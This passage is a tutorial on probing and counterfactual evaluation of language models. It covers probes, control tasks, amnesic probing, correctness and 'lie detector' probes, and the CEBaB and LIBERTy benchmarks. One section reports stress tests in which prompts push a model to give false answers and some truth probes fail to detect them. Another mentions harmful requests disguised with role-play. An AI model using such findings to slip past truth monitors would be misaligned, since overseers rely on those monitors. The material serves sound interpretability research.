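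7. Ask two people to label the same hundred question–passage pairs without discussing them, then calculate how far they agree beyond chance.
8. Discuss the disagreements, revise the written rule and repeat the test on a hundred new pairs.

For step 7, the percentage of agreement alone can mislead when a concept is rare. Suppose each annotator answers "yes" for 10 of the 100 pairs, but they agree on only 5 of these. They also agree on 85 pairs without the concept, so their overall agreement is 90%. Two people who each said "yes" to a random 10% would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

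κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A common rule of thumb is that annotators should reach a kappa of about 0.8. If two careful annotators still fall well short after several revisions, the concept probably combines several others. "Negation" might then be split into two concepts, one for explicit words such as "not" and one for verbs such as "failed", each with its own examples and CAV.

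## Probing a question-answering model for a concept

Once annotators can label a concept consistently, a researcher can test whether a model's activations contain it. Suppose the concept is "asks for a date". The researcher labels 1,000 questions yes or no, runs them through the model and records one layer's activations *h* at one token, usually the last token of the prompt. Some of the questions then serve to train a probe, typically a logistic regression:

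*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*))

This is the same kind of linear classifier that gives a CAV, and σ turns its total into a probability. With *w* = (2, −1), *b* = −0.5 and *h* = (1.2, 0.4), the total is 1.5 and *p* is 0.82. Probing measures only how well the classifier detects the concept, while TCAV also measures how the model's output changes along *w*.

The probe must be tested on the remaining questions, which it has not seen in training. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) put all the candidate answers to a question in the same half of the data, because otherwise a probe could train on one answer and be tested on another answer to the same question. If the researcher tries many layers, a third set of questions should decide which layer to report, since the best of 30 test scores will be partly due to luck.

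Accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other, so many studies report the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A high score on new questions shows that the layer encodes the concept, but not that the model uses it, because nothing in the test changes the model's output. The tense experiment by Ravichander and colleagues demonstrated this for sentence pairs. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) give an example using arithmetic problems with two to four steps, in which they replaced an earlier step's answer with a wrong one. In all five model set-ups, a linear probe detected the wrong step with an AUROC above 0.98. Yet among the problems with an inserted error, the same probe was close to chance at predicting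 whether the error would make the final answer wrong.

### Random labels as a control

A probe can also score well by learning the task with little help from the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech such as "noun" and "verb". For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "ran", for example, might have tag 17 wherever it appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

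They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe is barely better than the linear one at the real task but far better at memorising, so we can infer much less about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. The control also affects comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

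*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that activations can't contain information about random labels. Each random tag depends on the word, which activations do encode, so a high control score isn't due only to the probe. The paper's prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, although other results in the paper suggested that it was the more selective kind of probe. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a standard check, and low selectivity remains a good reason to try a simpler probe.

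The control needs adapting for labels that apply to a whole question. If every question had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new questions, so the control would always score at chance. The random labels should instead follow a feature that the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation vector from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well by recognising the position. One control gave all vectors from the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the shuffled control's by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model. For "asks for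 a date", one could similarly shuffle the labels among questions that start with the same two words.

### Removing the information

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers can remove the concept from the activations and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT's final layer in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from every activation vector, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the stripped activations to the part of BERT that predicts words.

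Removing any set of directions could damage a model, so they also removed an equal number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
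| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The part-of-speech result is the most convincing, because removing that information lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. A probe could detect where phrases start far better than the 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal.

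The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layer, leaving only 30, and random removal was almost as destructive. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy recovered to 97.3% for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had removed other information along with the grammatical relations.

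A null result is also limited evidence, because BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer needed them in the last one. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers might recover the rest. To apply it to question answering, one could remove the concept "asks for a date" and measure the change in the gap between the model's answer and the closest alternative, again comparing with random directions. Judging whether the change is the right size requires a separate comparison with rewritten questions.

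### BERT's layers during question answering

van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, carried out an early study of this kind on question answering. They trained BERT on three datasets: SQuAD, HotpotQA and bAbI, a set of 20 artificial reasoning tasks. The resulting models scored 87.9 on SQuAD and 93.4 on bAbI. On HotpotQA the score was 56.8 with some irrelevant sentences in the input and 80.4 with only the supporting ones.

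They then trained a separate probe at every layer, 12 in the smaller version of BERT and 24 in the larger, for each of five properties:

- the type of a named entity, such as a person or a place
- whether two expressions refer to the same thing
- the relation between two entities
- the type of question
- whether a sentence contains a fact that supports the answer

Besides probing, van Aken and colleagues plotted the tokens' activations in two dimensions for selected questions. One bAbI passage includes the sentences "Wolves are afraid of cats" and "Emily is a wolf", and the question is what Emily is afraid of. From such plots, they described four phases. In the early layers, words on similar topics lie close together. In the middle layers, entities move closer to their attributes, so "Emily" moves closer to "wolf". Next, the question's tokens move towards the supporting facts, here the sentence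 about wolves and cats. In the last layers, the answer "cats" separates from the other tokens.

The probe results broadly matched this order. Entity types became detectable first, references and relations later, and supporting facts mainly in the last layers. Training on questions hardly changed the scores for entities, references and relations, which BERT had evidently learned beforehand. But from layer 5 onwards, the SQuAD model encoded the question type better than BERT without this training, while the bAbI model lost some of this information, probably because bAbI's rigid sentences make the possible answers easy to identify. In the HotpotQA model, the probe for supporting facts was not very accurate at any layer, which may help explain that model's low score.

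The plots could also suggest why an answer was wrong. In one SQuAD example, a model wrongly answered "lectures", and the plot showed that it had matched the question with the wrong sentence, which contained that word.

These phases are a plausible description of what each layer encodes, but they aren't established steps in BERT's reasoning. The probes were non-linear and had no control tasks, and the researchers didn't remove any of the encoded information to test whether the model used it. For SQuAD, they counted whichever sentence contained the answer as the supporting fact. The model is trained to mark the answer in its last layer, so a probe would easily find that sentence in the late layers even if the model had never matched facts with questions.

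Amnesic probing and the study by Goel and colleagues have since shown that it is risky to infer that a model uses a property from a curve of probe accuracy across layers. Researchers have also moved from grammatical properties to broader ones, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or biased. A probe for one of these broader properties may be measuring something simpler.

### The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis

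Models tend to give correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones. A probe that appears to detect correctness might therefore detect only which answer the model gives the highest probability. Yu and colleagues proposed this explanation in September 2026 and called it the Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis.

An answer's basin, as mentioned earlier, covers every wording of that answer. Its mass is the total probability of these continuations. If *B*(*a*) is the basin of answer *a* to question *q*, then

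*m*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *q*), summed over every continuation *y* in *B*(*a*)

For free-form answers, Yu and colleagues estimated the mass by sampling many responses and counting how often each answer came up. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options.

The hypothesis has two parts. Before the model answers, some direction at the last prompt token indicates how concentrated the mass is on a few answers. After an answer, another direction at its last token indicates how much mass that answer has compared with its rivals. If *h*(*a*) is the average activation vector at the end of answer *a*, the second part means that a single direction *w* satisfies

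*w* · (*h*(*a*) − *h*(*b*)) > 0 whenever *m*(*a*) > *m*(*b*)

for every question. No real direction fits perfectly. In tests of the first part, linear probes put pairs of new questions in the right order of concentration 63–78% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Yu and colleagues trained probes on two kinds of answer pair to separate correctness from mass. The correct answer has more mass in an aligned pair, for example 0.7 against 0.2, and less in a conflicting pair. The probes always learned to score the correct answer higher, so the labels meant the same thing for both kinds. If the probes had learned correctness itself, they should have worked about equally well on new questions.

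The experiments used four Qwen and Gemma models and three datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (safety). The baseline chose the answer text with the highest average log-probability per token. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, probes trained on aligned pairs selected the correct answer more often than the baseline, and probes trained on conflicting pairs selected it less often.

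In another test, the probes never saw a correct answer in training. Each of 100 questions contributed only its most and least probable wrong answers, and the probe learned to score the more probable one higher. On ARC-Challenge, where random guessing gets 25%, these probes selected the correct answer nearly as often as probes trained on all kinds of answer:

| Model | Log-probability baseline | Probe trained on any answers | Probe trained on wrong answers only |
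|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |

Both kinds of probe in the table learned from mass alone, without correctness labels. On SafetyBench, the probes trained on wrong answers scored 53–67%, compared with 45–55% for the baseline.

The gap over the baseline is less impressive than it looks. The baseline scored each answer text separately, while the masses used to train the probes came from prompts that listed all the options. The probes may have done better only because the models answer more accurately when they can compare options. The probes trained on wrong answers may also have done better because they learned plausibility, since the more probable of two wrong answers is often the more sensible one. Plausibility would also favour correct answers.

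The earlier steering experiment also fits the hypothesis, since a vector meant to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B instead favoured whichever answer already had more mass. The hypothesis is also consistent with how such vectors vary with the pairs used to compute them. Yu and colleagues subtracted the activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones, averaging the differences over 80 aligned pairs and then over 80 conflicting pairs. When plotted in two dimensions, the two average vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions.

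The reversal was much weaker when a model wrote out its reasoning. On 188 maths problems from GSM8K, a probe selecting among 128 sampled solutions to each problem chose a correct one 78.7% of the time after aligned training and 70.7% after conflicting training. The difference would probably be larger without the easy problems, because even a bad probe will choose a correct solution when nearly all 128 are correct.

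### What the hypothesis leaves open

These results are a serious problem for probes that are trained on right and wrong answers and presented as correctness detectors. Such a probe could look accurate on most questions but fail when the model confidently prefers a wrong answer, which is when a detector would be most useful. The same applies to a "safety" or "bias" probe trained on SafetyBench or BBQ answers. In these experiments, though, "safe" and "unbiased" only meant correct according to the dataset's answer key. The results don't extend to probes that detect harmful requests or negation in a passage.

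Conflicting pairs also come from questions that the model gets wrong. On these questions, a direction for what the model treats as true would favour the same wrong answers as a direction for probability mass. Telling the two apart requires making a false answer probable on a question that the model would normally answer correctly.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this in the same month, though not as a reply to the hypothesis. Their prompts contained wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, which made a false answer to the next question more likely than the true one. In Llama 3.3 70B, three probes based on earlier work still ranked true answers above false ones, with AUROCs of at least 0.98. Six others scored between 0.40 and 0.79. Some truth probes therefore measure more than likelihood.

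But the three successful probes failed another test, in which the false answer followed a formatting instruction, such as whether to use round or square brackets, and the correct answer broke it. Their AUROCs fell below 0.15, meaning they almost always scored the false answer higher. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on simple facts, including questions where the prompt required the false answer and the model assigned it a probability above 99%. This probe scored 1.00 on both tests. The training examples seem to have mattered more than the type of probe, since all the probes were linear.

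Von Klinski and colleagues used only questions that the model answers correctly by default, so their findings are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues. A direction that represented the model's default answer could pass von Klinski's tests and still reverse on Yu's conflicting pairs. It is therefore safer to call such a probe "what the model would normally answer" than "correctness".

Comparisons between probes and the model's own confidence give mixed results. Gorbett and colleagues looked at the half of each dataset where a model was most confident in its yes-or-no judgements. On TruthfulQA, where 39% of these judgements were wrong, probes outperformed the model's confidence for all 15 models, by a median AUROC difference of 0.18 or 0.30 depending on the type of probe. For the simpler type, the median advantage was at most 0.05 on three other datasets. The TruthfulQA probes may also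 have learned cues in the answers themselves, since Chandak and colleagues found that a small model could often pick the right option in a version of this dataset without seeing the question. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found no consistent advantage over confidence in six models that write code.

Anyone who reports a correctness probe should therefore report the model's confidence as a baseline, and give separate results for questions where the model's top-ranked answer is right and questions where it is wrong.

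### Directions that work on other datasets

A probe's training data can contain other shortcuts besides likelihood. Correct answers may be shorter than wrong ones in one dataset but not in another, so a probe that relies on length will fail when the dataset changes. Bhandari, M R and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) by changing the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to detect whether that word was accurate. Every kind of answer appeared equally often with a positive and a negative label, so neither the answer nor the added word alone could predict the label.

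The new probes were trained on TriviaQA and tested on two other datasets without further training. Their AUROC was 0.68–0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57–0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. They beat ordinary correctness probes in five of six cases, although the ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA in two of the three models. The best layer was near the middle of each network. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the new probes read the added word, while the ordinary ones read the end of the answer.

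Bhandari and colleagues say that the labels rule out shortcuts based on the answer alone, but a non-linear probe can combine a feature of the answer, such as its length, with the "True" or "False" that follows it. Suppose 70% of correct answers are short and 70% of wrong answers are long. The rule "'True' after a short answer or 'False' after a long one" would be right 70% of the time without any information about correctness. Their best probes were mostly non-linear, so the transfer to new datasets is better evidence than the labelling scheme. The scheme also doesn't control for answer mass.

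Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, also in November, instead train on several contexts at once. Their method, CARE, learns one direction *w*₀ that all contexts share and a correction *w*ᵤ for each context *u*, perpendicular to *w*₀. It scores an example as

*w*₀ · *h* + *w*ᵤ · *h* + *b*

For an unfamiliar context, CARE can use the shared direction alone. In one test, the concept was "harmful request" and the contexts were plain requests and requests disguised with tricks such as role-play. In training, 95% of the harmful requests were disguised and 95% of the harmless ones were plain, so a probe could do well by detecting disguise. The test data reversed these proportions. With Gemma-2B, the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe fell from 94.5% to 46.5%, while the accuracy of CARE's shared direction fell from 91.0% to 81.5%. On WildGuard, a separate dataset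 of prompts, the shared direction was 79.7% accurate, compared with 66.5% for the best other method.

The method doesn't always fix a probe. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction's accuracy still fell to 44.5% on the reversed data. The method also requires someone to identify the relevant contexts beforehand.

Tests of a probe for question answering should cover different answer formats. *Causality ≠ Invariance* examined vectors that drive a model's performance on a task it infers from examples in the prompt. For the same concept, vectors from open-ended questions were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions. The paper also found a second kind of vector, from largely different parts of the model, that was more stable across formats. A researcher who trains a probe on multiple-choice questions should therefore test it on free-form answers before using it there.

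## Measuring a concept's effect by rewriting the text

Probes and erasure work on a model's activations. A more direct way to test whether a model uses a concept is to change the concept in the text and run the model again. *CEBaB*, a dataset of restaurant reviews, gives the example "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". To test the effect of service, one can rewrite this as "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The new version is a counterfactual text, which describes the same meal with different service. If the rewrite changed nothing else, any difference between the model's two outputs is due to the service.

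Researchers can also use this difference to check explanations. They compare the change that the rewrite caused with an explanation method's estimate of how much the service matters to the model's output.

### The causal concept effect

Let *x* be a text in which a concept has the value *c*, *x*′ the counterfactual text in which it has the value *c*′, and *f* the model's output. The effect on this one text, called the individual causal concept effect, is

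*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)

The causal concept effect for a whole population of texts is

E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*′)] − E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*)]

where E stands for the average. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) introduced this definition for image classifiers. The "do" means setting the concept to a value, rather than selecting texts that already have it. Restaurants with good food often have good service too, so a plain comparison of reviews that praise the food with reviews that criticise it would mix the two effects.

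In practice, researchers estimate the population effect by averaging over pairs of texts. Suppose a classifier gives each review three probabilities, for negative, neutral and positive:

| Review | With bad service | With good service | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | (−0.4, −0.1, +0.5) |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2) |
| Average | | | (−0.25, −0.1, +0.35) |

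Good service raises the probability of "positive" by 0.35 on average, but by 0.5 for the first review.

A gradient along a CAV, by contrast, describes only a small change in one layer's activations, and there may be no text that produces the new activations. The predicted effect can also be much larger or smaller than the real one. Suppose a review has a positive probability of σ(4), or 0.98, and changing the food from good to bad lowers the input to σ by 5. The probability falls to σ(−1), or 0.27, so the effect is −0.71. The slope of σ at 4 is only about 0.018, and multiplying it by 5 gives a predicted fall of 0.09.

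### CEBaB

*CEBaB* started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to edit them to make the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or unmentioned, leaving everything else unchanged. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled each text for the four concepts, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the goal of the edit.

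They then trained BERT to predict the star ratings. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, compared with 1.84 in the human ratings. The same change to service raised the model's rating by 1.42 stars and the human rating by 0.98. An explanation of the model should report the 1.42, even though service affects human ratings less.

As a baseline, the researchers used a simple form of matching. To estimate the effect of better service in the lobster review, the method searches for another review that praises the food, decor and service and doesn't mention noise, such as "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." It then subtracts the model's output for the original review from the model's output for the match. The match is about another restaurant, but it has the right values for all four concepts.

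The table shows the errors of some of the methods for this BERT model. The cosine error is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the estimate and the measured effect, so it depends only on direction and ranges from 0 to 2. The size error is the difference between the lengths of the two vectors. The L2 error is the Euclidean distance between them, which reflects both direction and size.

| Method | Cosine error | Size error | L2 error |
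|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching on concept labels | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

S-Learner uses a logistic regression to predict the model's output from the concept labels, then changes one label to estimate that concept's effect. INLP removes a concept from the activations in the same way as amnesic probing. Both methods beat matching on at least one measure, but most of the methods tested did not beat it on any. TCAV was no better than a random guess at predicting the direction of an effect, and worse than a random guess at predicting its size.

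The raw TCAV sensitivities used in *CEBaB* ignore whether the concept is to become positive or negative. If "good food" always has a positive sensitivity, the estimate is right when the food improves and exactly wrong when it gets worse, so the cosine errors average about 1. This may explain much of the TCAV result, although *CEBaB* does not establish the cause. A user who knew which change was intended could reverse the sign where needed. In a two-class version of the task, TCAV estimated sizes better than chance (an error of 0.30 compared with 0.52), but its cosine error was still 1.00.

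The reference is also imprecise, because people edit differently. For 176 edits, the dataset has a second edit of the same review with the same goal. Most of these pairs differed by at most one star in their final rating, but one star is about the size of the effect of service on human ratings.

### Letting a language model write the counterfactuals

Human edits are expensive and rarely exist for a new task. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had language models write the edits instead. The prompt has to specify what may change besides the concept being measured. In a CV, for example, a candidate's age may influence both education and work experience. To measure the effect of education, the prompt should hold age fixed, because age is a confounder, a common cause that could otherwise account for the difference.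 Work experience is a mediator if education influences it. The prompt should let it change when measuring education's total effect, but hold it fixed when measuring only the direct effect.

They tested this on five sentiment models with CEBaB's human edits as the reference. The table gives the mean of the three errors, averaged over all the models:

| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 |
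| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 |
| Matching with a specially trained encoder | 0.52 |
| Matching on concept labels | 0.58 |
| Random match | 0.66 |

Generated counterfactuals were clearly the most accurate. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster because it generates no text when used. Every method improved when it averaged over ten rewrites or matches instead of using one.

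Gat and colleagues also proposed a minimum requirement called order-faithfulness, which means that if an explanation ranks one concept change above another, the first must have the larger effect. They proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this requirement, while those based only on observed data can fail it when an unobserved factor influences the texts. The proof relies on the rewrites having the same average effect on the model as real interventions, which may not be true of a particular language model's rewrites.

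Rewriting the text twice can partly check whether a rewrite changed only the intended concept. *RATE* (2024), a study of the reward models that score answers when language models are trained, uses this approach. Suppose a model scores a review at 0.20 and a rewrite that describes better service at 0.70. If a second rewrite makes the service bad again, the score should return to 0.20. If the score is 0.35 instead, rewriting has changed something besides the service.

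### LIBERTy

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, published in January, object that human edits are only approximations of an effect that nobody can observe. They therefore wrote the process that generates the texts themselves. For each dataset, a structural causal model lists the concepts, states which ones influence which others, and gives an equation for each. In the CV dataset, the equation for work experience is

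experience = round(0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise)

with the result limited to 0, 1 or 2. A candidate aged 33–44 (coded 1) with a bachelor's degree (1) and a noise value of 0.2 gets 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1, which stands for 6–10 years of experience.

To create a counterfactual in which this candidate has a doctorate (3), the procedure keeps the noise value, changes the education and recalculates everything that depends on it. Experience becomes 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, or 11–25 years. GPT-4o then writes a new CV from these values, using the same template and invented personal details as before. It always chooses the most likely token so that random differences in wording don't affect the comparison.

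| Dataset | Text | The model predicts | Concepts | Text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 7 | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | One of three levels of quality | 8 | 998 |

The texts average more than 300 words, much longer than the reviews in CEBaB. In the disease dataset, the disease causes the symptoms, while in the other two datasets the concepts cause the outcome.

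In one pair of interviews, changing a nurse from male to female also moves the nurse from the psychiatric department to intensive care, because the equations link gender to department. The nurse also says they first trained as a licensed practical nurse instead of a registered nurse, which the equations don't explain. GPT-4o evidently added this change, so even these counterfactuals aren't perfectly controlled. Human annotators found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the CVs.

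### Two ways to score an explanation

One of the two measures Toker and colleagues use is error distance, the mean of the cosine, size and L2 errors. For example, if the measured effect is (−0.4, −0.1, +0.5) and the estimate is half of that, the cosine error is 0 and the other two errors are both 0.32, so the error distance is 0.22.

Order-faithfulness turns the requirement from Gat and colleagues into a score. It compares two concept changes in the same text and checks, class by class, whether the explanation puts them in the right order:

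| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of education | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Measured effect of volunteering | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Measured difference | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Estimated effect of education | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Estimated effect of volunteering | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Estimated difference | −0.05 | −0.10 | +0.15 |

The differences have the same sign for two of the three classes, so the score is 2/3. Without ties, random estimates would average about 0.5. The measure uses only the order, so it suits methods whose importance scores have their own scale.

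### Eight methods and five models

The five models to be explained are now old. DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model were trained on the task, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o received only instructions. The eight explanation methods fall into four groups.

The first approach uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to write counterfactuals. The second uses five kinds of matching, each of which searches a set of 500 texts for the three most similar ones with the desired concept value. Two of these compare predicted concept labels, one exactly and the other using the predicted probabilities. The other three compare the texts' activations in, respectively, a general sentence encoder, an untuned DeBERTa, and a DeBERTa trained to predict the same outcome as the model being explained.

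The third group is linear erasure with LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could detect about a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. The estimated effect is the difference between the outputs before and after erasure. Toker and colleagues used LEACE only for diseases, because a symptom can be absent, whereas removing a candidate's gender is not the same as changing it. The last method combines ConceptSHAP with CAVs and gives only global explanations.

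| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, label probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, exact labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, untuned encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linear erasure (diseases only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The winning method did best when the model being explained was also a DeBERTa trained on the task, with an error of 0.16 and an order-faithfulness of 0.88. For GPT-4o, its error was 0.48 and its order-faithfulness was 0.70, only slightly better than matching on label probabilities (0.52 and 0.68). Some of its advantage therefore probably comes from using an encoder that resembles the model being explained.

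The erasure result may be unrepresentative. According to the paper, the researchers used final-layer activations to calculate what to remove, but removed it at the embedding layer, where the model may encode the concept differently.

For global explanations, they ranked the concepts by the size of their effects and measured the fraction of concept pairs each method put in the right order. ConceptSHAP with CAVs scored 0.44 for violence, 0.33 for diseases and 0.45 for CVs, all below the 0.5 expected from a random ranking. For T5 on the disease data, it got only 4 of the 21 pairs right. Matching with the task-trained encoder scored 0.86, 0.88 and 0.78, though these are averages over all five models and ConceptSHAP's are over only three. One likely reason for ConceptSHAP's low scores is that it measures how well concepts reproduce the classifier's performance, not how much they change its output.

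Even the best method, matching with the task-trained encoder, made errors that would matter in an audit. For GPT-4o on the CVs, the three concepts with the largest measured effects were work experience, education and race. The method's top three were education, work experience and age, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed race.

### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

The text pairs can also show how strongly a model reacts to each concept, without any explanation method. Toker and colleagues added up the absolute changes in class probabilities. In the interviews with nurses, changing gender gave a total of 1.31 for the trained Qwen model, 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Llama, compared with an effect of 1.27 built into the equations. In the CVs, GPT-4o's sensitivity to race, gender and age was also lower than the built-in effects.

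They suggest that developers trained these models to ignore demographic information. This is plausible for GPT-4o, whose sensitivity to the nurse's department (1.20) was close to the built-in effect (1.23). However, GPT-4o had never seen the training data, so it could not have learned that gender mattered so much in this invented hospital. Its sensitivity to race in the interviews was also higher than the built-in effect (0.72 compared with 0.48). Llama's sensitivity in the interviews was between 0.21 and 0.23 for every concept, including department and seniority, so its low figures don't indicate special treatment of demographics.

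### Why the ranking changed

When CEBaB provided the reference, the error was about 0.3 for generated counterfactuals and 0.58 for matching on concept labels. On LIBERTy, generated counterfactuals did worse than matching, with an error of 0.55 compared with 0.45. Toker and colleagues attribute this reversal to how the reference texts were made. CEBaB's crowdworkers made small edits to short reviews, and a language model given the same task produces similar edits. In LIBERTy, a change to one concept can spread to others according to equations that Gemini was not given. A rewrite that changes a nurse's gender but not the department looks careful to a reader, but it differs from the reference.

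Matching has its own advantage on LIBERTy, because the texts it chooses from come from the same equations and language model as the reference texts. Each benchmark thus favours the method whose texts most resemble its reference. The ranking of matching methods also differs between the benchmarks. On CEBaB, matching with an encoder trained to predict the star rating did no better than choosing matches at random (both had an error of 0.66), but on LIBERTy the equivalent method came first.

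The choice of prompt probably makes little difference to the error. In a smaller test on the CVs, the prompt from Toker and colleagues' main experiments, which names the confounders and mediators, had an error of 0.57, while one that listed all the other concepts had an error of 0.54. The paper nevertheless describes the first prompt as the best.

The right reference depends on the question. An employer checking a screening model for discrimination may ask whether it treats two equally qualified candidates differently because of their gender. The right test for this direct effect is a small edit that changes the candidate's gender but not the qualifications. LIBERTy measures total effects, which also include the effect of any differences in education that its equations attribute to gender. An explanation could be accurate about one effect and wrong about the other, so an evaluation should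 specify which one it measures.

### Limits of LIBERTy as a reference

A language model wrote all of LIBERTy's texts, and people may express the same concepts less directly. The causal graphs are also assumptions. One comes from a study of nurses in Minnesota, and the other two from medical knowledge and general statistics. Toker and colleagues argue that the graphs needn't be true, because the aim is to measure how a model reacts to changes in its input, whatever causes those changes in real life. This is correct but incomplete, because the graph determines which other concepts change along with gender. A different graph would give different counterfactuals and therefore different effects for the same model.

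All three tasks are classification with three fixed classes. For open question answering, one could instead measure how an edit to the passage or the question changes the gap in score between the model's answer and the next-best answer. Neither CEBaB nor LIBERTy shows which explanation methods would predict that change well.

### Building a causal graph from chains of rewrites

The graphs in LIBERTy describe how the texts were produced. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (June 2026), Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues proposed using a graph as the explanation itself. Its arrows run from the text to the concepts the model perceives, between those concepts, and from them to the prediction.

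The method first has the model classify the texts. The model then proposes concepts that distinguish its predicted classes, and records for each text which classes each concept supports. For example, it might record a headache as evidence for both migraine and sinusitis.

Next, the model rewrites the texts to create combinations of concepts that are rare in the original data. To weaken the link between light sensitivity and migraine, it might turn "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" into "I feel a strong headache since this morning." The method accepts a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did. Otherwise the model tries again, up to five times. The model then rewrites each accepted text again, producing a chain of rewrites.

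Finally, an algorithm infers the arrows from the pattern of dependencies. If fever adds no information about the prediction once we know about facial pressure and congestion, the graph has no direct arrow from fever to the prediction.

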